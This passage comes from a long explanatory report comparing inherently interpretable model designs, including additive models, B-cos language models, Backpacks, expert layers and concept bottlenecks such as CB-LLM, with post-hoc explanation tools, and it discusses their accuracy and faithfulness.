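| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| California housing | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Bike rentals | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |

The plain additive model did as well as the opaque models on all three classification tasks, but worse on the three that required predicting a number. The largest gap was on bike rentals, probably because the features interact strongly. Adding terms for pairs of features closed most of that gap. Koike ran XGBoost and several other models at their default settings, so tuning might change the smaller differences.

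Larger benchmarks favour opaque models. The leading entries in *TabArena* (2025), which covers 51 datasets, were neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the strongest version of its neural network for tables leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points on the benchmark's Elo scale. On a standard Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons out of four. But Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a lead of 0.001, like the one on the census data, would still count as a win. An opaque model can therefore lead such a ranking without being much more accurate than an additive one.

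Evidence from high-stakes decisions is more favourable to Rudin. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, though, so matching it doesn't prove that simple rules match the best machine learning. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. It asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box entries, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

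A bank may have to try several transparent models to find a good one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at classification.

### Why text is harder

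Both of Rudin's conditions are harder to meet in most text tasks. She describes language as largely "non-noisy", because the input usually determines the answer. For example, a complaint about a late delivery has the same topic whoever reads it. Complex models can keep improving on such tasks, and neural networks dominate them.

Text also lacks meaningful columns. A simple model could use one column per word, but then it would miss the difference between "good" and "not good". Using one column per phrase would make the table enormous, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases. Most possible phrases never occur in the training data, and many of the rest occur only once.

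A task with text as its input can still be noisy, such as predicting from a letter whether a borrower will repay. A simple model may be accurate enough to make the lending decision if something else first turns the letter into useful columns of data.

None of these small models can write a letter or answer an open question. In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin still argues that simple models can match black boxes on loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check the output, such as outlining organs in medical images. But she says "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers don't know what interpretability means for them. Designers of purpose-built language models are trying to define it, and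 Rudin's results on tabular data don't show whether they will succeed.

### Using a language model to build a transparent one

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, used a language model to help build a transparent classifier that runs without it. Their additive version is called Aug-GAM, though they have also used the names *Emb-GAM* and Aug-Linear. It splits a text into short phrases and passes each phrase $x_i$ through the language model separately to get an embedding $\phi(x_i)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds up the embeddings and fits a single set of weights $w$ to the total:

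$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + w^\top \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w^\top \phi(x_i)$$

Here $g$ converts the expected output to a scale on which scores can be added, as the logarithm did in the loan example. The result is transparent because each phrase contributes one number, $w^\top \phi(x_i)$, to the right-hand side. In a film review, "not good" might contribute −1.6 and "great cast" +0.9.

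Singh and colleagues compared Aug-GAM with BERT, a small language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights, on four text-classification datasets. On financial news, Aug-GAM classified 92.8% of sentences correctly, versus 85.0% for a simple phrase-counting model and 98.0% for BERT fine-tuned on the task. Across the four datasets, Aug-GAM trailed BERT by 4 to 6 percentage points. Aug-GAM's embeddings came from BERT fine-tuned on the same data, so much of the gap is probably due to scoring phrases separately. Stronger language models may have changed the size of this gap since then.

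The researchers also tried using Aug-GAM for the cases where its predictions were most confident and BERT for the rest. When each handled half the cases, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone.

Their second method, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree. An ordinary tree might check whether a review contains "not good". Aug-Tree prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and keeps those that don't make the split worse, so the same branch can also match "bad" and "dull". The tree methods were less accurate than the additive ones on these datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) similarly uses large pretrained models to help choose which features to combine in an additive model.

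Whether a hybrid's explanation is complete depends on when the opaque model is used. Once Aug-GAM is fitted, it is a dictionary with one number per phrase, and anyone can recompute a decision by adding the numbers. This fully explains which phrases produced the output, but not why each phrase has its number, which depends partly on BERT. Aug-GAM can also score phrases that appear in none of the training examples. If the language model associated a religion with bad credit, the dictionary might give that religion a negative score without any evidence from the bank's own records. An auditor could look up that entry, but reading the whole dictionary would be impractical, since one of the film-review datasets produced 108,800 three-word phrases.

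The explanation is less complete if the language model also reads each new application. Suppose it scores every letter for "stable income", and an additive model combines that score with others. The additive model still shows exactly how each score affects the total, but the language model may have lowered the income score because the letter mentioned the applicant's religion. The explanation would then give low income as the reason. Concept bottlenecks have the same problem.

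## Do redesigned layers explain predictions better than tools applied afterwards?

A bank that needs a language model to read letters may still want scores that add up to the decision, as in an additive model. Several tools estimate such scores for ordinary models. Some designers have instead rebuilt the model's layers so that the prediction is a sum of readable parts.

### Scoring words in an ordinary model

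A hypothetical classifier rejects a letter if it contains "bankrupt" or "insolvent". Its rejection score is $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if "bankrupt" and "insolvent", respectively, are present and 0 if they are absent. A letter with both words scores 1.

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For this letter, the score is already at its ceiling, so the gradient is zero for both words, which wrongly suggests that neither word matters. In a real model, each word is a vector, so the usual tool, input × gradient, multiplies each entry by its gradient and adds up the products.

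Removing one word at a time fails here too, because "insolvent" keeps the score at 1 when "bankrupt" is deleted. Deleting words in combination would solve the problem, but a 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations, so two popular tools take samples. Shapley value sampling adds the words in random orders and averages each word's effect. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a small linear model to the results.

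Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the score rises until both words are half present and then stays flat, so each word gets 0.5. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. However, they depend on the baseline, and the path passes through vectors that lie between words and don't correspond to any text.

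Removing a word can also give a model input unlike its training data, which is the problem Guide Labs' validity condition addresses. BERT's pretraining includes masked words, but its later training on a task such as classifying letters usually doesn't. Guide Labs avoids the problem in Steerling-8B by representing missing input with the mask token from the model's own training.

### How a B-cos model turns a prediction into a sum

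An ordinary neuron computes $w^\top x + b$, which equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w) + b$. The constant $b$, called the bias, belongs to no input word, so a sum over words leaves it out. A neuron can also respond strongly to an input that barely matches its weights, as long as the weights are large. The B-cos transform, which Böhle and colleagues developed for image models in 2022, removes the bias and fixes the length of the weights:

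$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is $w$ rescaled to length 1, and $B$ is usually a little above 1. If two inputs of length 1 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with the weights, raising $B$ from 1 to 1.5 changes their responses from 0.9 and 0.3 to about 0.85 and 0.16, so the ratio between them grows from three to more than five.

Training rewards a high score for the right class. Because the weights can't grow longer, a neuron can respond more strongly to a given input only if its weights align more closely with that input. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns that matter for the task, and words that match these patterns poorly contribute little.

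For any particular input, the factor $|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$ is just a number, so the layer multiplies the input by a matrix that depends on the input. Attention and the remaining nonlinear functions can take the same form. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single one, and the logit for class $y$ becomes

$$\ell_y = \sum_i W_{y,i}(X)\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $X$ is the whole text. Each term is one token's contribution, and nothing is left over.

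This sum is exact, but it is less informative than the sum in an additive model, because the multiplier for each word depends on all the other words. If "debt" contributes −0.8, deleting it may not raise the logit by 0.8, because the other multipliers change too. The sum also treats attention weights as fixed, so it omits any effect a word has by directing attention to another word. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with negation. The phrase "not good" tends to get a sensible total, but the contribution of "good" within it is positive in some reviews and negative in others.

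Wang and colleagues adapted the design to language by converting pretrained models. They removed every bias term and the nonlinear functions in the final classifier, replaced the linear transformations with B-cos transformations initialized with the original weights, and then fine-tuned the model on its task. On film reviews, the converted model reached its best validation performance in about 4,300 training steps, compared with 6,700 for ordinary fine-tuning.

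### B-cos models against post-hoc tools

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between a purpose-built language model and post-hoc tools applied to its ordinary counterpart. They fine-tuned three small pretrained models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) as both ordinary and B-cos models. The models sorted news by topic (AG News), judged film reviews (IMDB) and detected toxic posts (HateXplain).

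They explained the ordinary models with six tools: input × gradient, Shapley sampling, LIME, a version of integrated gradients that handles one word at a time, raw attention weights, and DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers. They also applied the tools to BERT and RoBERTa models trained with Saloss, an extra training objective meant to make explanations more faithful.

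Three automatic measures scored the explanations:

- Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, after masking the words the explanation ranks highest. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the average drop when only those words remain. Lower is better, and a negative score means that the model became more confident.
- The pointing game joins two texts from different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on the right text. A score of 50 is no better than chance.

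The table gives the results for BERT, using whichever tool scored best on each measure.

| Dataset | Measure | Best tool, ordinary BERT | Best tool, Saloss BERT | B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Comprehensiveness | 52.2 | 59.4 | 64.2 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| | Pointing game | 84.5 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | Comprehensiveness | 58.3 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| | Sufficiency | 2.4 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
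| | Pointing game | 71.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain | Comprehensiveness | 44.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| | Sufficiency | 2.4 | 13.2 | −4.9 |
| | Pointing game | 67.2 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

Across all three models, B-cos scored best in 23 of 27 cases. Three of the four exceptions were in the pointing game, the only measure that doesn't mask words. On RoBERTa, for example, DecompX scored 90.4 on AG News, compared with 86.6 for B-cos.

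This pattern matters because the masking measures have two weaknesses. They put the models in the unfamiliar situation described above, and they compare explanations of different models. If a B-cos model loses confidence more easily when words are masked, its comprehensiveness will rise even if its explanations are no better. This may have happened on HateXplain, where input × gradient scored 19.2 on ordinary BERT but 44.9 on B-cos BERT, though the B-cos model may instead be easier to explain. Running Shapley sampling and DecompX on the B-cos model would help to separate these possibilities, but the ablation study applied only input × gradient to it.

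The built-in sum still did better than input × gradient on the same B-cos model, scoring 59.7 against 44.9 for comprehensiveness and 77.6 against 53.6 in the pointing game. When Wang and colleagues computed the sum on ordinary BERT, ignoring its bias terms, it scored 44.9 for comprehensiveness and 70.2 in the pointing game, about as well as the best post-hoc tools. So part of the benefit comes from the calculation itself, which also works on an ordinary model, and the rest comes from the redesign.

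### What the conversion costs

Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on AG News and by 2.1 points on HateXplain, from 80.8% to 78.6%. On IMDB it fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, which is about 50% more errors. Additional pretraining after the conversion recovered much of this loss. After 20 rounds, accuracy on IMDB reached 92.9%, and the pointing score rose from 70.7 to 75.0.

Explanations are much cheaper to produce. On IMDB, a B-cos explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 for DecompX and 37 for Shapley sampling.

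A more worrying drawback is that the conversion can change what the model relies on. In the HateXplain test set, 49% of posts containing the word "black" have a toxic label. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, while the B-cos versions classified 57% to 74% as toxic, depending on $B$. The smaller increases could be due to chance, but the increase to 74%, with $B = 2.5$, is large. High values of $B$ concentrate the prediction on fewer words, and one of those words may be a poor reason for it. The explanation can reveal this problem by highlighting that word, but a bank that converted its model to make it explainable might still end up with a more prejudiced one.

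### What people thought of the explanations

Five annotators rated explanations for 50 news items and 50 posts on which the ordinary and B-cos models made the same prediction. For each text, they saw the B-cos explanation and three post-hoc ones in random order. They scored how easy each explanation was to understand and how closely it matched the reasoning a person would use. The B-cos explanations did significantly better on both measures.

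These ratings measure plausibility, not simulatability or usefulness. Also, every news item had fewer than 40 tokens and every post had fewer than 25.

### B-cos models that generate text

Wang and colleagues also converted two models that write text, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. They tested the explanations on sentences with a known clue to the right next word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the clue to "herself" is "Katherine". They scored each explanation as 1 divided by the clue's rank in it, then averaged the scores, so a perfect average is 1.

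On grammar sentences, B-cos GPT-2 scored 0.76, and the best post-hoc tool on ordinary GPT-2 scored 0.74. Both scored 1.0 on a task about who received an object. B-cos Llama led by more, with 0.70 to 0.62 on grammar and 0.99 to 0.48 on the object task, but that comparison left out the two tools that did best on GPT-2. Like the annotators' ratings, this score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

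The converted models predicted text about as well as the originals. GPT-2 improved slightly and Llama got slightly worse, although the test text came from the same collection as the text used for their extra training.

Every explanation in these tests concerned a single class or a single next word. A long answer involves hundreds of next-word choices, each with its own list of word scores, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a reader could make sense of all those lists together. They also did not convert a model with more than about 1 billion weights. They advise against word scores for tasks that need several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge, where concepts or written reasons may be more informative.

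### Backpacks, or sums of word senses

In a B-cos model, a word's contribution can mean something different in every sentence. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, fixed what each word can contribute. Every word $x_j$ has 16 "sense vectors" $C(x_j)_\ell$ that never change with context. The model's representation at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

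$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{\ell ij} \ge 0$$

The logits are a linear function of $o_i$, so a person can list the words that each sense promotes, and that list is the same in every sentence. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", and another promotes "settled". Context changes only the weights $\alpha$, which a standard transformer computes, so the explanation shows which senses produced a word but not why those senses received high weights.

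The largest Backpack had 170 million weights and matched a 124-million-weight transformer trained on the same text, so the readable design needed about 37% more weights. It predicted the last word of long passages better but did worse at grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

Hewitt and colleagues tested the senses mainly by editing them. One sense of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried gender stereotypes. Turning down that sense in the Backpack reduced the average ratio between the probabilities of the likelier and less likely of "he" and "she" from 4.3 to 2.2. In the transformer, removing a gender direction from the word's vector only reduced the ratio from 7.0 to 6.7. This is evidence that Backpacks are easier to control, but Hewitt and colleagues did not compare the Backpack's explanations of predictions with those of a post-hoc tool. They also say that Backpacks aren't inherently interpretable,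 because they believe no architecture is.

They did not test larger models or other languages. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same formula to Chinese characters.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) restricted the hidden state instead. After chosen parts of each layer, their model replaces the activations with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned library. Each code is either on or off, so faint activations can't carry information as they can with neurons. People interpret a code by looking at the texts that activate it.

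The clearest evidence comes from an artificial language in which sequences of digits record moves between 100 hidden states. The model had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but it learned separate codes for individual states. These codes identified states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's made the model predict almost as if it were in the other state. However, this model used only one code at a time, and only 64% of its moves were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. A version that used 128 codes at a time was almost as accurate as the ordinary model, but having so many active codes makes its states harder to read.

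The largest language model in the study had 410 million weights. With eight codes per attention head, it predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. An ordinary model with 160 million weights did as well as the version with codes.

Tamkin and colleagues compared codes to single neurons, which is a weak test because neurons are known to be hard to interpret. In their 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues still call the behaviour of codebooks in larger models an open question.

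### Layers built from specialists

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted the design because it saves computation. If each expert handled a single topic, the router's choices could also serve as an explanation.

Most such models have too few experts for that. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) raised the number to 262,144 per layer in *MONET*. To save memory, they stored 512 versions of each half of an expert, so that any first half can combine with any second half ($512^2 = 262{,}144$). They trained models with up to 4.1 billion weights and compared them with ordinary LLaMA-style models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the better version of MONET averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks without worked examples, and the ordinary model averaged 52.0%.

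That is a well-matched test of capability, but the test of explanations is much weaker. Park and colleagues inserted sparse autoencoders into a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and its average benchmark score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on where they were inserted. The drop shows how much damage a sparse autoencoder does when it replaces part of a model. An auditor can use one to read the model without inserting it, and the benchmark scores don't measure which features are easier to understand.

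The labels given to individual experts also need checking. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds". It responds to SO2 and CCl4, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like names of product recipes. The expert may respond to letters followed by numbers more than to chemistry, in which case the label would mislead an auditor.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first asked which features of a network make its neurons readable. They trained small models on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides a known set of concepts. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, and they averaged these neurons' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose with wider layers and with fewer neurons active at once. With a similar total number of weights, a model with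 wide layers scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower model.

Their design, MoE-X, combines both properties. Its experts together act like one very wide layer, and a simple activation function (ReLU) sets many neurons to exactly zero. The router gives priority to the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than approaches based on sparse autoencoders.

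The chess result is one of the few in which a redesigned network beat a post-hoc tool applied to a closely matched model. But linear probes would have been a stronger comparison than the sparse autoencoder. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found that they recover more of the board. The chess score also measures only whether a neuron detects a property, not whether the model uses that neuron to choose its move.

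Later work suggests ordinary expert models may already have some of these advantages. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined twelve models and found that single neurons inside experts often detected a concept almost as well as larger groups of neurons, while single neurons in models without experts did much worse. The effect was stronger in models that used fewer experts at a time. The experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. A bank that chose a general-purpose model with experts to save money might therefore also get more readable neurons.

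It is still an open question whether designing experts specifically for readability is worthwhile. In the LessWrong post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a researcher building on MONET describes the project as a bet and asks for collaborators.

### Which designs faced a strong post-hoc tool

Only B-cos models faced several strong tools applied to the same pretrained model after ordinary fine-tuning, and only on classification and next-word tests.

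| Design | Largest model described | Ordinary model used for comparison | Post-hoc rival for the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | About 1 billion weights | Same pretrained model | Six tools on classifiers; weaker set on Llama |
| Backpack | 170 million | Transformer trained on the same text | None; only rival ways to control the model |
| Codebook features | 410 million | Same pretrained model | None; only single neurons |
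| MONET | 4.1 billion | LLaMA-style model trained on the same amount of text | Sparse autoencoders on a different model, scored on capability |
| Wide layers, the basis of MoE-X | Small chess model | Narrower chess model | Sparse autoencoder |

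## Does predicting through named concepts give better explanations?

The designers of a concept bottleneck choose the concepts first, then train the model to score each one and to base its output on those scores. With codebook features or experts, people have to work out what each unit means after training.

### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described the standard version. One network, $g$, turns an input $x$ into a score for each concept, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A second and usually much simpler function, $f$, turns those scores into the prediction, $f(\hat{c})$. The training examples need labels for both the right answer $y$ and the concepts $c$, because training combines two losses:

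$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term, the task loss, penalizes wrong answers. The second, the concept loss, penalizes wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ were zero, the values in the concept layer would not have to match the named concepts, and the model would be an ordinary network.

In joint training, developers minimize both losses together. In sequential training, they train $g$ first and then train $f$ on $g$'s scores. In independent training, they train $f$ on the true concept labels, and $f$ receives $g$'s scores only when the finished model is in use.

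Koh and colleagues tested the design on images. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of bird photos. Bottlenecks using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, had higher error rates of 19.9% when trained jointly and 24.0% when trained independently. On knee X-rays, the bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The researchers also trained linear probes post hoc to find the same bird attributes inside the ordinary network. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint bottleneck. This result favours building concepts into the network over probing for them afterwards, at least when concept labels are available to train the whole network.

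### A review classifier with three concepts

In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether a restaurant review is positive. Given the review "Superb food, but it's a steep climb to the door", it misclassifies "steep" as a remark about prices. The final layer multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds the results. The last column shows the result after a person corrects the "overpriced" score to 0.

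| | Score | Weight | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty food | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Slow service | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Overpriced | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Constant | | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Probability of "positive" | | | 38% | 87% |

The explanation is exact, as in an additive model, and the correction changes the output by the amount the explanation predicts. But it begins at the concept scores. It shows that "overpriced" lowered the total by 2.4, but it doesn't show that the word "steep" was responsible for the "overpriced" score. To find that out, someone would have to apply a post-hoc tool to $g$, which is still an ordinary neural network.

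### Why designers add an unnamed channel

If another review praises only the live music, none of the three concepts applies, and the classifier has almost no information to base its prediction on. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy whenever its concepts leave out something that matters for the task.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a large loss of accuracy when a model predicts only through a small set of named concepts. With only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%.

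The unnamed units form a side channel $z$, so the prediction becomes $f(\hat{c}, z)$. Suppose the side channel adds 1.2 to the total for the uncorrected restaurant review, raising it from −0.5 to 0.7 and the probability of "positive" to 67%. The named concepts still point to "negative", so we can only attribute the positive prediction to the unnamed units.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring this dependence by replacing the side channel with a value unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. One reason can be that a linear final layer can't represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so the model may use the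 side channel to encode the combination.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is disabled. In a model that judged whether a face looked young, the penalty shifted much of the final layer's weight onto named concepts, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. When a task's concepts are inadequate, the penalty forces a choice between accuracy and a complete explanation. Debot and Marra tested only image models.

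### How concepts leak

Even without a side channel, the concept scores themselves can carry extra information. Suppose that, among reviews that never mention service, the review classifier gives "slow service" a score of 0.1 for happy reviews and 0.4 for unhappy ones. Both scores are below 0.5, so both are correct as yes/no predictions. But the final layer can use the difference to distinguish happy reviews from unhappy ones, and the explanation will then attribute part of a bad rating to slow service.

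This problem, called leakage, can be worse for the reader of an explanation than a side channel, because the explanation attributes the leaked information to the wrong concept. A side channel's contribution can at least be shown as unexplained.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the answer:

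$$\text{CTL} = \frac{I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)}{H(y)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the concept is known. A negative result counts as zero. If $H(y)$ is 1 bit, and the true concept provides 0.2 bits of information about the answer while the predicted concept provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3.

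Leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that continuous scores for randomly chosen concepts can still produce good predictions, and that adding more random concepts increases the leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that predicts only through their meaning should do no better than chance. In the paper's tests, a bottleneck with continuous, automatically labelled concepts leaked strongly.

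A low leakage score alone doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 on the measure above, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

### How well the remedies work

Independent training removes the pressure to leak, because $g$'s scores are not used to train $f$. Moreau and colleagues say that it tends to minimize leakage but reduces accuracy, as it did on the bird photos.

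Sequential training is less effective because $g$'s continuous scores carry extra information that $f$ can learn to use, even if $g$ learns its concepts without being trained on the task. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of a severe lung condition, joint and sequential models leaked about equally. The study attributes the leakage to missing concepts, and expanding the concept set raised accuracy from 69% to 79%.

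Rounding each score to yes or no would erase the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 in the review example. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but reducing accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (2026) supports the claim about leakage. When its researchers deleted concepts in tests on bird photos, models with yes/no scores lost accuracy fastest, which suggests that they depended on a few accurately named concepts.

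Penalizing correlated concepts has worked less well. *Promises and Pitfalls* found that it doesn't fully prevent leakage, since a concept can be independent of the other concepts and still carry information about the answer. Moreau and colleagues instead penalize a version of the CTL score during training. They report much lower leakage with accuracy close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and say the method also works on text alone. But they evaluate leakage with nearly the same measure they train the model to reduce, so an independent check such as the shuffling test would be more convincing.

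Their paper also describes CT-CBM, a text model that keeps only concepts it can detect reliably. During training, a side channel absorbs the information the concepts miss, and the developers remove this channel afterwards.

### Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that people edit. To encourage this, he adds a loss that trains the model to answer correctly when someone has set every concept to its true value. For each bird species, the final layers of this hybrid and a strict model shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important units. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with a strict model.

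The hybrid therefore seems to use its concepts much as a strict model does. But its accuracy in identifying birds was 26 percentage points higher than the strict model's, and a list of its top concepts leaves out the information responsible for that gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model with the same concepts would explain no more and be far less accurate. That is a good reason to use the hybrid for identifying birds, but a weaker one for a bank that has to rule out a hidden influence on its decisions.

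The extra loss doesn't make every correction safe either. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the model's average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. A new loss that penalizes harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, with the worst increase in loss averaging 0.0054 without the new loss and 0.0004 with it. Still, a person who corrects three of the 50 concepts can't assume that the prediction has improved.

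### CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck for language

Most of this evidence comes from images. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the design to large text datasets. Their method, CB-LLM, turns a pretrained language model into a classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists typical features of each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews. This produces between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
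2. A sentence-embedding model scores how similar each concept is to each training text.
3. An automatic correction changes a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from the list for a different class than the text's true one.
4. The language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer with few nonzero weights learns to predict the class from the concept layer, after a ReLU function has removed any negative activations.

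The table shows the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly, with RoBERTa as the language model.

| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, CB-LLM matches the ordinary model to within about half a point. But the correction encodes the correct class in the concept labels. If a positive restaurant review mentions high prices, the correction still sets the score for "Overpriced" to zero because that concept comes from the negative list, and the model learns to score the concept as absent. Any concept score above zero also reveals the class. A leakage measure that treated the corrected labels as the truth would miss this because those labels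 already contain the class.

As one would expect from such labels, some of the published explanations include concepts that fit the predicted sentiment but not the review's text. One customer complained that a $25 haircut now cost $32, and CB-LLM's top five reasons for predicting "negative" included "Excessive fees" but also "No valet service". For a positive review praising a venue's food and staff, the top five included "Engaging podcasts".

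An editing experiment provides better evidence that the names match what the concepts represent. When Sun and colleagues disabled the concept "Overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews described something as overpriced. For the other 21%, the concept may have represented more general dissatisfaction, or the judge may have missed a complaint about price.

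### Did people rate the explanations as faithful?

Sun and colleagues also paid online workers to evaluate what the paper calls faithfulness. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name and the five texts that activated the concept most, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the name. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, while the baseline, which combined two earlier designs that use a language model to label concepts, averaged 2.75. In the second task, workers saw each model's top five reasons for a prediction and chose the better set. They preferred CB-LLM's reasons 50% of the time and the baseline's 29% of the time.

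The study was small, with five concepts and five texts from each of four datasets and three workers per question. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because the researchers labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset for it to save computing time. The paper's appendix describes a different baseline, made of randomly chosen texts and concepts. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports scores of 4.03 out of 5 for CB-LLM and 3.15 for random texts, so the workers were lenient in their ratings.

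Neither task measures whether an explanation matches the computation. The first partly tests semantic faithfulness because it checks the concept's name, but it uses only the texts where the concept is most active. It can therefore miss leakage in weak activations, such as the 0.1 and 0.4 in the review example. In the second task, workers could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the reasons sounded sensible. The study shows that people preferred CB-LLM to another concept-based design, but it did not compare CB-LLM with the general-purpose alternative, an ordinary fine-tuned model with a post-hoc tool.

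### The version that writes text

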